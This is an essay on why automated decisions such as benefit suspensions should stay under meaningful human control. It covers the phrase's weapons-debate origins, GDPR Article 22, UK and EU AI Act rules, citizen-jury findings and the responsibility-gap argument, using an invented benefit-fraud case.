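# Why Automated Decisions Should Stay Under Meaningful Human Control: The Justifications and How Well They Hold

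## What meaningful human control of a decision is

Meaningful human control is a standard for decisions that software makes or shapes. A decision meets the standard when it responds to human reasons and people can fairly hold someone responsible for it. Having a person somewhere in the process is not enough. The phrase comes from debates about weapons, but European data protection law had separately included a similar idea decades earlier. People now ask for human control of decisions about benefit payments, loans, diagnoses and exam marks, for several reasons.

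An invented case can help test those reasons. A woman works part-time and receives a monthly benefit that tops up her wages. Her benefit office runs a fraud-detection tool that compares claims with payroll and bank records. Her employer misses a payday and pays her two months' wages together in March. The tool flags her claim as probable fraud and proposes suspending the benefit. An official with a hundred other proposals in the queue clicks "approve". Her payment stops, and she gets a letter a week later.

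If the official opened her file, saw the doubled wage and weighed it, his click recorded a judgement, though a poor one. If he clicked because the tool is usually right, the payment would have stopped without him, and he added only his name to the log. The log looks the same either way. The click may even have hurt her, because the main legal protection in Europe covers only decisions that rest *solely* on automated processing. If a signature counts as human involvement however little thought lies behind it, the official removed her case from that protection by clicking without reading the file.

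### Degrees of human involvement

In the case described, a human is in the loop. The same office could use the tool in other ways, or not use it at all.

| Arrangement | Who does what | In the benefit case |
|---|---|---|
| Human only | A person gathers the facts and decides | The official reads the claim and the payslips and decides whether to suspend; there is no tool |
| Human decision with machine advice | A person decides and treats the machine's output as one piece of evidence | The official investigates, finds a risk score among the papers, and writes his own reasons |
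| Human in the loop | The system proposes; nothing takes effect until a person acts | The tool proposes a suspension, and the payment continues until the official clicks "approve" |
| Human on the loop | The system decides; a person supervises and can intervene | The tool suspends the payment at once, and a supervisor watching a dashboard can restore it |
| Machine only | The system decides and nobody watches individual cases | The tool suspends the payment and sends the letter; a person looks only if she complains |

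The table sorts arrangements by the person's position in the process, not by how much control the person has. A supervisor on the loop who notices forty flags from one employer, suspects a payroll fault and switches the tool off has controlled those forty decisions rather well. An official in the loop who has one minute per file and no access to payslips has controlled very little. The position does determine what happens by default. If an overworked official is slow to review a case, the claimant keeps her money during the delay when the human is in the loop, but goes without it when the human is on the loop.

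Machine advice can also become a human-in-the-loop arrangement more easily than the table suggests. An office can describe its tool as advisory and then set daily targets that officials can meet only by agreeing with it. If the software determines the result in practice, the decision is automated, even if an official signs it. The evidence on reviewers bears on how often officials fall into the habit of agreeing.

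### Where the phrase comes from

Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation concerned with the control of weapons, put the phrase into circulation. Its *Killer Robots* (2013), a commentary on British policy, argued for a positive obligation in international law to keep individual attacks under meaningful human control. Its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013), addressed to diplomats meeting in Geneva that November, warned that having a person "in" or "on" the loop does not by itself ensure control. The memorandum gave the example of someone who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and has no other information. The benefit official can be in the same position, clicking "approve" whenever a flag appears and knowing nothing else about the case.

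Many governments that would not support a ban on autonomous weapons showed interest in the phrase "meaningful human control", probably in part because it was vague. Roff and Moyes acknowledged that the word "meaningful" mainly signals that the concept still needs a shared definition. By the time Moyes published *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016), states, organisations and individual writers were using the phrase in different ways, and they differed in what they wanted to control. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, observed that the phrase was spreading without the words "over individual attacks". The shorter phrase could mean control over weapon systems, over their critical functions or over each attack.

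The phrase remained ambiguous in the same way when people began applying it to civilian decisions. In the benefit case, a ministry controls the tool in the sense that it bought it and can withdraw it. A technical team controls a critical function, the threshold above which a claim is flagged. Both can do their work carefully while nobody controls what happens to this claimant in March. Controlling the threshold may well prevent more wrongful suspensions than any official does, and a government could reasonably spend its money there, but it would not ensure that anyone had considered this claimant's suspension.

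The analogy with weapons also has a limit. Nobody can undo an attack, but an office can restore a stopped payment with arrears. In civilian life, a good procedure for challenging decisions afterwards can therefore partly replace the prior control that war requires. It can't replace it entirely, since someone who goes a month without rent money can lose their tenancy. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven extended "meaningful human control" to civilian technology by making it more general. They proposed two conditions, tracking and tracing, meant to fit self-driving cars as well as weapons.

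### The older legal line

Lawmakers had been working on the civilian problem since the 1970s, without using the phrase "meaningful human control". France's data protection law of January 1978 barred courts from basing any decision that assesses a person's conduct on an automated profile of that person. The rule for administrative and private decisions was weaker, prohibiting only the use of a profile as the *sole* basis. The word "sole" has caused trouble ever since, because it is unclear how much a human must do before the profile is no longer the sole basis.

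Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive spread the idea across the Union. It gave people a right not to be subject to decisions with legal or other significant effects that were based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate things such as their work performance, creditworthiness or conduct. Member states could allow exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law, with safeguards such as a chance for people to give their point of view. In its 1992 explanatory memorandum, the European Commission gave a reason that still holds: software output looks objective, so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate his responsibility.

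The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, replaced the directive. Its Article 22 keeps the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and drops the requirement that the processing evaluate personal traits. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision.

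Article 22 gives the benefit claimant limited protection. She has no contract with the benefit office and never consented to the tool, so if her suspension was solely automated, the office would have to rely on a law that authorises it. The guaranteed right to human intervention does not apply under that exception, so her safeguards depend on what the authorising law contains. If the official's click counts as real involvement, Article 22 does not apply at all. Regulators have partly closed this gap by refusing to count token gestures.

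The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU and later rewrote its rules on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The Act lets organisations take significant decisions without meaningful human involvement on most legal grounds, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. When they do, they must tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British claimant keeps these safeguards if the official in her case clicked without looking, because an empty click is not meaningful involvement.

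Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, comes closer to requiring control. Makers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it), interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits, so it very probably covers a tool that proposes suspensions. But Article 14 does not generally require a human in the loop. Supervision from on the loop can satisfy it, and a system that lets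 an official overrule a flag complies even if the official never does so.

These high-risk duties do not bind anyone yet. An amending law already in force postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028 (Clubic, *EDRi : « On a l’impression que la Commission écoute davantage ceux qui enfreignent les règles »*, 2026). The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists by area, including public benefits, and the later one to AI built into regulated products. *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (Society for Computers & Law, 2026) also names education and employment among the listed areas. For now, an EU claimant has Article 22 and her national law, while a British claimant has the rewritten rules, in force since February 2026.

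In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The changes have not passed. The Commission's version would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a statement that a significant decision may rest solely on automated processing only where one of the three exceptions applies. It would also allow such a decision to count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, reads the proposal as a shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

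The reversed sentence is probably the smaller worry, since "not unless" and "only where" permit the same decisions. The contract clause changes more. A human could make almost any decision, so the contract exception would hardly ever apply if "necessary" were read strictly. The Commission wanted to rule out that reading, but its wording may leave "necessary" with little effect. Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of EDRi, interviewed by Vorniceanu (2026) in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, objects that if necessity depends on how a company designs its service, automation becomes lawful simply because the business model requires it.

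Member states have wavered on the change. An early draft in the Council, where their governments negotiate, dropped it, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The compromise text of 21 May 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), returned to the article and restored the language of a right, but its explanatory recital still allows a company to automate a decision that a human could take. Under the recital, companies should choose the less intrusive of several equally effective automated solutions, but this comparison leaves out the option of a human decision. The Council settled its position on 21 October. As White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* the next day, talks on a final text must wait until the European Parliament has agreed its own position. The existing Article 22 applies until a new law takes effect.

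### Instrumental and non-instrumental grounds

None of these laws settles why a human should be involved in a decision. An instrumental reason would be that human control produces better outcomes, above all fewer errors. A non-instrumental reason would hold even if the machine decided equally well or better.

The instrumental ground depends on numbers, and the numbers move. Suppose that a share *e* of the people whom the tool flags have done nothing wrong. The reviewing official rescues a share *c* of these innocent claimants, and by mistake lets off a share *s* of the guilty ones. His review reduces the total number of errors only if

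$$e \cdot c > (1-e) \cdot s$$

Suppose an official reviewing a tool's flags clears 60% of the people wrongly flagged and 5% of those rightly flagged (these figures are invented). If 10 flags in 100 are wrong, he corrects 6 errors and introduces 4.5, so his review reduces the total. If the office then buys a better tool and only 4 flags in 100 are wrong, the same official, equally careful, corrects 2.4 errors and introduces 4.8, so his review increases the total.

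Cutting off an innocent person is surely far worse than paying a fraudster for another month. If it is ten times worse, the review stays worthwhile until fewer than about 1 flag in 100 is wrong. Weighing the errors this way lowers the threshold, but a sufficiently accurate tool will still pass it as long as the official sometimes lets off the guilty. Someone who supports human control only for its accuracy should therefore expect to give it up one day, at least for routine cases, and already has reason to prefer whatever arrangement makes the fewest serious mistakes.

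Non-instrumental grounds do not lapse in this way. Dignity is the clearest example. If letting a machine decide a person's livelihood wrongs her, it wrongs her even when the machine is correct. Many accounts of accountability are also non-instrumental, because the claimant wants a person who owes her an answer, and a low error rate does not give her one. Attention to the particular case can be either kind of ground. An official who notices the doubled wage prevents a mistake, which is an instrumental benefit, but the claimant may add that she was owed that attention even if the tool would have cleared her by itself. Judgement and clear procedure can also be defended on either ground, so it matters which version a defender has in mind.

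The laws also mix instrumental and non-instrumental grounds. Article 14's stated purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which sounds mostly instrumental. The French rule of 1978 made no exception for accurate profiles, which suggests a non-instrumental ground, though its drafters may just have distrusted the computers of their day.

If a reason for human control still holds as machines improve, acting on it means giving up more as they do. In the example with the better tool, human review lets some fraud go undetected, and many people would gladly accept that. But if the office went back to human-only decisions and its officials suspended more innocent claimants than the tool had, keeping a human in charge would harm those extra claimants. A defender of the non-instrumental ground has to hold that, for those claimants, what they get from a human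 decision is worth the harm.

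## The reasons citizens give when they deliberate about automated decisions

People who defend human control on non-instrumental grounds claim that people get something from a human decision that is worth a few more errors. Several organisations have asked the people concerned whether they agree. The most useful answers come from mini-publics, groups of citizens chosen to reflect the population who learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. Citizens on these panels have generally wanted people to keep control over significant decisions about individuals. They have also tended to finish more favourable to AI than they started, which makes it less clear what their demand for control can justify.

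### How a mini-public works

The best-known form of citizen deliberation is the citizens' jury, which the American Jefferson Center developed in the 1970s. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two juries that followed the usual steps. The organisers advertised on a job website and a volunteering website and received 451 applications. They chose 18 people in Manchester and 18 in Coventry to roughly match the English census on age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. They excluded anyone with special knowledge of the subject or a stake in it. Each juror was paid £500 for five days in February 2019. The jurors heard and questioned expert witnesses, some neutral and some arguing for a position, listed advantages and drawbacks in small groups, and then voted anonymously. Three overseers with no stake in the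 result checked the materials for bias.

The organisers of a deliberative poll give participants the same questionnaire before and after a discussion and measure how their answers change, rather than asking for a verdict. *Enhancing public sector AI* describes one that Arnesen's team held online in Norway in 2022. The team drew names at random from the national population register and assigned 118 of the 207 people who took part to discuss AI in the public sector. The other 89 discussed carbon capture and served as a control group, because their answers about AI would also have changed if the news had shifted Norwegians' opinions in the meantime. Participants read briefing material beforehand, then spent five hours in small groups with an automated moderator and in question sessions with experts.

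Citizens' assemblies usually draft their own proposals. EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, convened one for French-speaking Switzerland over two weekends in November 2025. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses and received 734 completed questionnaires. Of those respondents, 177 were willing to take part for four days, and a weighted lottery selected the 40 members.

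None of these methods yields a true cross-section, because most people who are invited decline. In the Norwegian poll, 61% of participants had higher education, against 36% of those who were picked by lottery but stayed away, according to the supplement to *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), by Arnesen, Broderstad, Fishkin and colleagues. In Switzerland, fewer than 3 in 100 of the people contacted volunteered. Organisers can correct for age or schooling, but it is much harder to correct for whatever makes a person willing to spend two weekends discussing automated decisions.

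The conclusions of a mini-public differ from poll answers partly because a poll often reaches people before they have thought about the question. In April 2018 the RSA, a British charity that promotes public debate, had YouGov survey 2,074 adults. Only 32% knew that organisations were using AI to make decisions, yet 60% opposed automated decisions in recruitment and in criminal justice. The same year the RSA brought together a jury of between 25 and 29 people, a group it called diverse and representative, for four days. It asked them, "Under what conditions, if any, is it appropriate to use automated decision systems?" (*Democratising decisions about technology*, 2019). By the end, the jurors were open to software that decides who gets a pay rise or promotion, because they hoped for an unbiased assessment, and they broadly supported automated decisions in the National Health Service (NHS).

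Learning explains only part of that gap, because the form of the question also matters. In a poll, a respondent who thinks "yes, as long as somebody checks" has to pick a point between support and opposition, whereas the RSA asked its jurors for conditional answers like this one. So a jury that accepts automation under conditions hasn't necessarily changed its mind.

### What the panels concluded

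The RSA's jurors set as their main condition that human oversight be proportionate to the stakes. For significant decisions, they wanted a person involved, and they wanted whoever was affected to be told with empathy and given a chance to discuss the decision. They also wanted independent audits and accountability measures, such as a legal requirement to explain decisions and a right to appeal. They would accept incomplete explanations if the results were good enough.

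Van der Veer's juries had to weigh explanation against accuracy. For each of four scenarios, the organisers described three automated systems: a simple one that was fully explainable but less accurate than a human expert, one in between, and a deep-learning system that was more accurate than the experts but provided no explanation. The 36 jurors voted as follows.

| Scenario | Full explanation, below expert accuracy | Partial explanation, expert accuracy | No explanation, better than experts |
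|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching a donor kidney to a patient | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors' reasons account for the split fairly well. They valued an explanation largely for what somebody could do with it. They thought a stroke patient needs the right diagnosis quickly, and that doctors don't usually explain how they reached one. A patient on the kidney list needs a match that works, which one juror compared to winning the lottery, where nobody cares about the order of the balls. In recruitment, jurors doubted that there was a single best candidate, so extra accuracy mattered little, while a rejected applicant could use an explanation to do better next time. In criminal justice, they thought an explanation could help an offender work on particular problems and help people spot biased data.

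The difference between health and other fields may be smaller than the votes suggest. As van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge, the witnesses in the health scenarios included a patient waiting for a kidney, while those in the other scenarios were recruiters and criminal justice experts who would use the systems. No witness spoke about being turned down for a job by software. The organisers also chose the accuracy levels to make the choices clear, and did not claim that real systems perform that way. Juries in Ireland and Australia have since considered health care on its own.

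All three options were automated, so these weren't votes against human control, but they do bear on it. The organisers had tried to match the jurors' prior opinions to the RSA's 2018 survey, which asked how comfortable people were with fully automating more decisions as accuracy improved. Of the 36 jurors, 23 were not very or not at all comfortable. Since 33 jurors chose the unexplained system for kidneys, at least 20 of those 23 chose it. Their general unease about automation evidently didn't stop them from choosing the most accurate system when a life depended on the match.

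A public dialogue in Cambridgeshire addressed human control more directly. The research agency Hopkins Van Mil ran it for ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme. In November 2025, 95 residents, recruited to broadly reflect the UK population, spent five days on an online platform responding to fictional uses of AI by councils, and 29 of them then attended a workshop. ai@cam's *Public dialogue on AI in local government* reports that they set few absolute limits, though many thought AI should never make a final decision. After further discussion, some groups narrowed this to decisions about people or about things that directly affect their lives, especially where vulnerable adults or children are concerned. Participants could imagine software grading a pothole and sending out a crew, but they didn't want it to decide an appeal against a school exclusion, and they were particularly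 uneasy about it making final decisions about money.

Suspending a benefit clearly crosses that line. Some of the residents put benefits, housing and social services among the areas too complex and consequential for any use of AI. Most disagreed and would have allowed AI anywhere in the council's work under the right conditions.

ai@cam's *AI in Local Government* (2026) reports how 26 of the residents reacted when they met the leaders of six real council projects in May 2026. They liked a tool that reads the maps in planning applications, which one resident called a data project rather than a human one. They were wary of systems that would label tenants as vulnerable. They agreed that a named human must be responsible for any decision or action in which a council uses AI.

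The Swiss assembly had a much broader brief. Its members chose their own themes, and their 20 proposals cover subjects such as a federal AI office, retraining for people who lose their jobs, and a label for human-made work. None of the proposals requires a human to make any particular kind of decision. The demand for control appears in the preamble, which the organisers compiled from remarks that members made at the end. The members reject AI that makes decisions in their place and call for limits on its autonomy, under the motto "AI, good servant, bad master". They did not reach this view by working through cases, as the British juries did, and it gives little guidance on where the limits should lie.

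Nesta, a British innovation charity, instead asked the public about two specific tools in 2025. In 36 workshops, 281 members of the public and users of social care weighed the benefits and risks of Consult, which analyses responses to government consultations, and Magic Notes, which reduces social workers' paperwork. They advised on which uses were acceptable and recommended safeguards, and the developers of both tools accepted every recommendation. Officially, neither tool makes decisions about people, but a social worker's notes affect what happens to a family. The Cambridgeshire residents, who also considered Magic Notes, insisted that the social worker check and edit the text and make the decisions.

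### Five kinds of reason

The reasons citizens give for these conclusions fall under accountability, procedural clarity, professional judgement, context and human contact. These categories are a little artificial, because someone who says "I want to speak to a person" may want an explanation, sympathy or a different decision.

Accountability came up on all the British panels that considered decisions about people. "You can't hold AI responsible can you", one Cambridgeshire resident said. Residents there wanted a named person for every application so that a council could never blame the technology. Several brought up the Horizon scandal, in which the British Post Office prosecuted people who ran its branches because faulty accounting software showed money missing. RSA jurors asked whether a human would always be responsible for what a computer had decided. In Manchester and Coventry, the question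 of who answers for a wrong decision came up only in the health scenarios, even though jurors cared least about explanations there. Perhaps they thought of accountability as something for the inquiry afterwards. One juror wrote that an explanation of a kidney match matters only when a case goes wrong.

Participants seem to want a person who could have decided otherwise and who has to justify the decision. A council could technically meet their demand by naming someone, without providing such a person. The name of the official who clicked "approve" on the part-time worker's suspension is already in the log, and that doesn't help her.

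Procedural clarity, for participants, meant knowing that software is in use, what information it uses and how to challenge the result. RSA jurors who would accept an automated verdict on their promotion still wanted to know its criteria where possible. Cambridgeshire residents wanted councils to be able to work backwards from a decision about a property to show how staff, data and AI had each contributed. Would-be tenants complained that the existing system for bidding on social housing, which did not yet use AI, showed them only that they ranked somewhere between 11 and 20. These reasons support human control less directly than they may appear to. The system that gave the best explanations in van der Veer's scenarios was automated, and a benefit claimant who gets a full, accurate explanation from a machine has much of what clarity requires and needs a person mainly when she wants to contest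 the decision.

The Cambridgeshire residents valued professional judgement, so they repeatedly said that machines should take the routine work and leave staff time for what needs thought and tact. But they worried that planning officers would turn into auditors of a machine, lose the ability to read maps themselves, and stop checking carefully because the machine was usually right. They asked for protected time and training. A Coventry juror described the same risk, known as automation bias, for doctors, who might distrust themselves beside a machine that is almost always right and follow it into its occasional mistakes. These participants valued judgement as a means to good decisions, and they already suspected that putting a professional next to the machine doesn't guarantee that judgement will be used.

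Citizens' most concrete concerns were about missing context. A single mother may need a flat near her own mother, who looks after the children, and a system that ranks homes may not account for this mattering more to her than the number of bedrooms. In some streets people leave a sofa outside for neighbours to take, and a camera on a bin lorry could report it as dumped rubbish. A summary of several hundred planning objections might leave out one that only one person raised. The benefit claimant's doubled wage is another example. But missing context is also an argument for better data. When the Cambridgeshire residents discussed software that predicts who will become homeless, some thought that adding protected characteristics such as ethnicity or disability would give a fuller picture of each person. Others feared discrimination and were uneasy about monitoring vulnerable people at all.

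Some citizens also want to deal with a human being. RSA jurors thought empathy was essential when delivering a significant decision to someone. Cambridgeshire residents said that people phone the council when everything else has failed, and that elderly or vulnerable callers may need a human voice. Other researchers have interviewed people about this "human touch". The kidney scenario showed most clearly that people can want human contact without wanting a human to make the decision. Jurors were content for the machine to choose the match without explaining why, but still wanted a doctor to tell the patient and answer questions. A kind messenger with no power to change the decision would partly satisfy the wish for contact, though people who ask for a "dialogue" about a decision presumably expect that it could make a difference.

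Norwegian survey experiments suggest that this wish grows as machines take over technical work. Johannesson and Arnesen found in a 2025 paper that when officials use AI, citizens tend to care less about the officials' technical expertise and sometimes also want officials who are more like themselves. *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?* (2025), from fAIrgov, a research project on public attitudes to AI in government, summarises the paper.

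Accountability and some form of human oversight recur most widely. Context and contact recur whenever the decision concerns a person, and fade when it concerns a pothole. But participants also pulled in opposite directions:

- Accuracy competes with explanation, and jurors settled the contest differently in different fields.
- Consistency competes with attention to the individual. Cambridgeshire residents wanted systems that standardise decisions and staff free to make exceptions, and called this a balance without saying where it lies.
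- Some jurors valued a custody sergeant's experience of offenders, while another liked the deep-learning system because it would remove the bias of individual officers.
- Some residents wanted to opt out of AI altogether. One, who is hard of hearing, praised her bank for holding a detailed profile of her needs and hoped that the council would do the same.

Several of these disagreements are partly about which humans would be in control. RSA jurors supported automated decisions in the NHS, which they trusted, but worried about facial recognition used by the police, whom some of them did not trust. Cambridgeshire tenants said the council knew their homes were freezing and did nothing. Someone with that experience would find little reassurance in being told that a human will decide. People demand human control most firmly when they expect the human to be competent and on their side.

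### Support for AI often rises with deliberation

The Norwegian poll provides the best evidence on how deliberation changes opinions, because it had a control group. The organisers asked about three uses of AI: deciding where to settle refugees, which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work, and who gets parole. The average answers below are on a scale from 1 (very strong opposition) to 7 (very strong support), where 4 is neither support nor opposition.

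| Use of AI | Discussed AI: before | Discussed AI: after | Control group: before | Control group: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settling refugees | 4.28 | 5.22 | 4.19 | 4.26 |
| Sick-leave meetings | 4.32 | 5.17 | 4.00 | 4.06 |
| Parole | 3.58 | 4.49 | 3.49 | 3.42 |

The control group's views barely changed. Subtracting those small changes leaves a rise in support of between 0.8 and 1 point for each use, which is large for one afternoon. Average opinion on parole went from mild opposition to mild support. Parole was still the least popular of the three uses, so people became more willing to allow AI in all three without changing their view of which decisions were most delicate. Reweighting the sample by age, gender and county made essentially no difference.

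Other panels, with weaker designs, also suggest that people become more favourable to AI after taking part. Thirty-nine of the 40 Swiss members filled in an exit questionnaire, and on average they reported a more favourable view of AI than before. Nesta found that taking part increased trust and confidence in the public sector's use of AI. The RSA thought its process had calmed some of the more alarmist fears. Arnesen, Tai and Serban, in *Deliberation and AI Optimism*, treat a rise in optimism as an established result of deliberative polls and ask how it varies between demographic groups in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Cambridgeshire is a partial exception. When residents returned after six months, they were more impressed by what the tools could do, but also more worried about jobs, energy and water. Some now said that a council should first ask whether it needs AI at all.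 The residents had spent those months living with AI at home and at work, so the workshops alone can't explain the change.

Some of the suspicion that pollsters record probably comes from ignorance and will fade as people learn, but the demand for human control need not fade with it. The Norwegian questions asked whether authorities should be open to using AI when deciding, without specifying who would have the final say. Arnesen presents the sick-leave tool as a prediction that helps the welfare administration choose whom to invite. A person can move from 4 to 6 on that question and still insist that a case worker decide. Similarly, the Swiss members became more favourable to AI and asked for a relationship of control in the same four days.

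So the rise in support mainly weakens the case for keeping AI out of public decisions. It weakens the case for human control only where people wanted control because of the same fears, such as the fear that software is always less accurate than an official. Researchers would learn a lot more by asking people before and after deliberation who should have the last word on several kinds of decision than by measuring general support again.

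### What surveys add

Surveys reach more people than panels do, and the better ones reach a more typical group. In the RSA's 2018 survey, 64% were not very or not at all comfortable with fully automating more decisions as accuracy improved, and 26% were fairly or very comfortable. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) compared answers to the same questions before and after ChatGPT's release, from about 1,500 respondents in 2022 and a similar number in 2023. Both samples were representative of the Swiss population. The share who found AI in decision-making not acceptable at all rose from 23% to 30%, and the share who wanted decisions made by humans only rose from 18% to 26%. These figures are now dated, but they show that hearing a lot about AI doesn't necessarily make people more favorable to it.

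Opinion in Norway seems to have moved in the opposite direction. fAIrgov, which has tracked it since 2018, reports as a preliminary finding that citizens' knowledge of AI and their support for its use in the public sector have grown together. The two countries may differ, but their citizens were also asked different questions. The Swiss could choose a human-only decision, so their question was closer to one about control.

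In a 2025 Norwegian study by Broderstad, Arnesen and Johannesson, 2,979 public administrators were the most optimistic about AI in public services and the most supportive of using it to resettle refugees. The 1,898 elected representatives came next, and the 4,206 citizens were the most sceptical. The citizens also reported knowing the least about AI, which may explain their scepticism, but they could equally be sceptical because they are the people the decisions would affect.

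The questionnaire that preceded the Swiss assembly is more recent, but its response rate was about 10%, so it isn't properly representative. About 70% of respondents wanted public authorities to regulate the development of AI strictly, and 90% wanted systems to tell people when they are dealing with a machine, but 56% expected AI to improve health care and diagnosis significantly. In a Nesta survey, 52% leaned towards public consultation before public bodies adopt AI tools, while 20% thought experts were better equipped to decide. Three quarters called consultation at least important for pensions and benefits. People who want a say over whether an office adopts a tool don't necessarily want a human to decide each case, and a community given that say could choose full automation.

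*Why (not) use AI?* (2025), by Mun and colleagues, examined how 197 people justified their verdicts on ten possible uses of AI, some in health and some that would replace workers. When people found a use unacceptable, they often appealed to rules about what is right and less often weighed costs against benefits. Such objections are mostly non-instrumental, so better tools would not necessarily remove them. *Exploring citizens' stances on AI in public services*, a study of a Norwegian welfare case, found that transparency, trust in government and confidence in human oversight were among the things that made citizens view AI positively. Oversight was a condition of acceptance there, as it was for the RSA's jurors.

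### Does a public demand for human control justify it?

The argument from democratic legitimacy doesn't need the citizens' reasons to be correct. It goes roughly like this:

1. Public bodies exercise power over people in the name of the public.
2. The way they exercise it should answer to what the public would want after informed discussion.
3. After informed discussion, citizens want people to keep control over significant decisions about individuals.
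4. So public bodies have a reason to keep people in control of those decisions, even where officials think automation would work better.

Arnesen defends something close to the second step when he argues that authorities can keep their legitimacy only if citizens deliberate about how and where those authorities use AI. The step is plausible, because voters may choose a park over a road without proving that parks are better, and they can surely choose a slower benefit office in the same way. The argument applies less directly to banks and employers, who don't act in the public's name, though a legislature could bind them for the same reason.

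Even for public bodies, the conclusion is only that there is *a* reason, which other reasons may outweigh. If officials would suspend more innocent claimants than the tool would, a majority's preference for officials seems a weak justification to give someone who lost her rent money as a result, unless claimants share that preference. Panels that reflect the general population contain few claimants. For its second phase, ai@cam added three participants from the earlier online stage to include more people from lower socio-economic groups, especially those with experience of social housing. That helps, but three participants are too few to tell us much about what claimants want.

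A mini-public of forty people also has no mandate. Its conclusions carry authority only as evidence of what everyone would think under good conditions, so anything that spoils those conditions weakens the third step.

Citizens' preferences may rest on mistaken beliefs. Many Cambridgeshire residents pictured every AI system as something like ChatGPT, which invents facts and consumes a lot of energy, and were surprised to learn that the map tool was small and needed few resources to run. A more serious problem is that people who ask for a human reviewer may believe that reviewers catch most mistakes. If reviewers don't, citizens get the reviewer they asked for without the protection they wanted. This objection is strong against the instrumental reasons for wanting a reviewer, but much weaker against the wish for somebody answerable, which doesn't depend on how many mistakes the reviewer catches.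 Participants' worries about complacency also show that they weren't entirely naive about reviewers.

Another worry is that the briefing may determine what participants conclude. On these panels, the people teaching participants about AI were mostly people who build or study it. An EPFL professor introduced the subject to EPFL's assembly, and in Cambridge the leaders of the six projects presented their own work. Participants may not notice a slant. The Swiss members rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11, but they couldn't have marked it down for leaving out arguments they never heard. The Norwegian experiment combined the briefing, the discussion and the experts, so it can't show which of them raised support. Still, AI researchers would probably tilt a panel towards AI. That makes the rise in support the more doubtful of the two findings, and the demand for human control rather more credible,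 because it persisted despite such briefings.

Published summaries can also frame what participants said. In its web summary of the first Cambridgeshire phase, ai@cam states that "Humans must remain central to all decisions that affect people's lives". It omits that participants drew few hard red lines, that some groups narrowed their objection to cover only final decisions, and that a majority would allow AI in any council service under conditions. A minister who read only the headline would think the public's views were stricter and simpler than those expressed in Cambridge.

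Critics of citizens' panels, including Petit and Oleart, object that sponsors use the panels to shield themselves from criticism. The sponsors certainly have interests. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, helped to fund the RSA's jury, and Meta was a partner in the four-country poll. ai@cam funds the kind of project that its residents assessed, and people from the organisations behind both of Nesta's tools sat on its advisory group. The developers of those tools accepted every recommendation, which may mean that the public had real influence or that it asked for nothing inconvenient. The sponsor also chooses the question, and a panel that spends its time on safeguards for a tool has less chance to reject it. A good test is what the sponsor would have had to give up if the panel had said no. The first Cambridgeshire phase does fairly well on this test because its findings helped to set the criteria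 by which ai@cam picked projects, but by the second phase the projects had already been chosen.

Citizens' reasons may still be good ones, but an institution can't use them to justify whatever it calls human control. Cambridgeshire residents asked for staff with protected time to check the machine's output, a named person responsible for the result and an accessible way to challenge it. The benefit office in the example has an official with a hundred files in his queue. That isn't what the residents asked for, so the office couldn't defend his click by saying that the public wants a human in the loop.

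## Accountability and the need for someone to answer

The Cambridgeshire resident who remarked that you can't hold AI responsible had arrived at an argument that philosophers have debated since 2004. Applied to decisions about people, it goes like this:

1. When a decision wrongly harms someone, somebody should have to answer for it.
2. It is fair to make a person answer for a decision only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over it.
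3. When a system decides by itself, nobody has both the knowledge and the control.
4. So when such a system does harm, there is nobody whom it is fair to make answer.
5. Decisions that can seriously harm people should not end like that, so a person must keep control of them.

Philosophers call the situation in step 4 a responsibility gap.

### Where the argument comes from

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, supplied the name and the reasoning behind the second and third steps. Matthias argues that an ordinary machine's operating manual describes what the machine will do, and so transfers control and responsibility from the manufacturer to the user. If someone burns down their house with a candle, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because candles don't normally explode. But no manual can describe what a machine will do if it keeps learning after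 it leaves the factory. In one of his examples, a lift system in an office tower adapts to the traffic by trial and error and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings in use. The mistake also wasn't a defect, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

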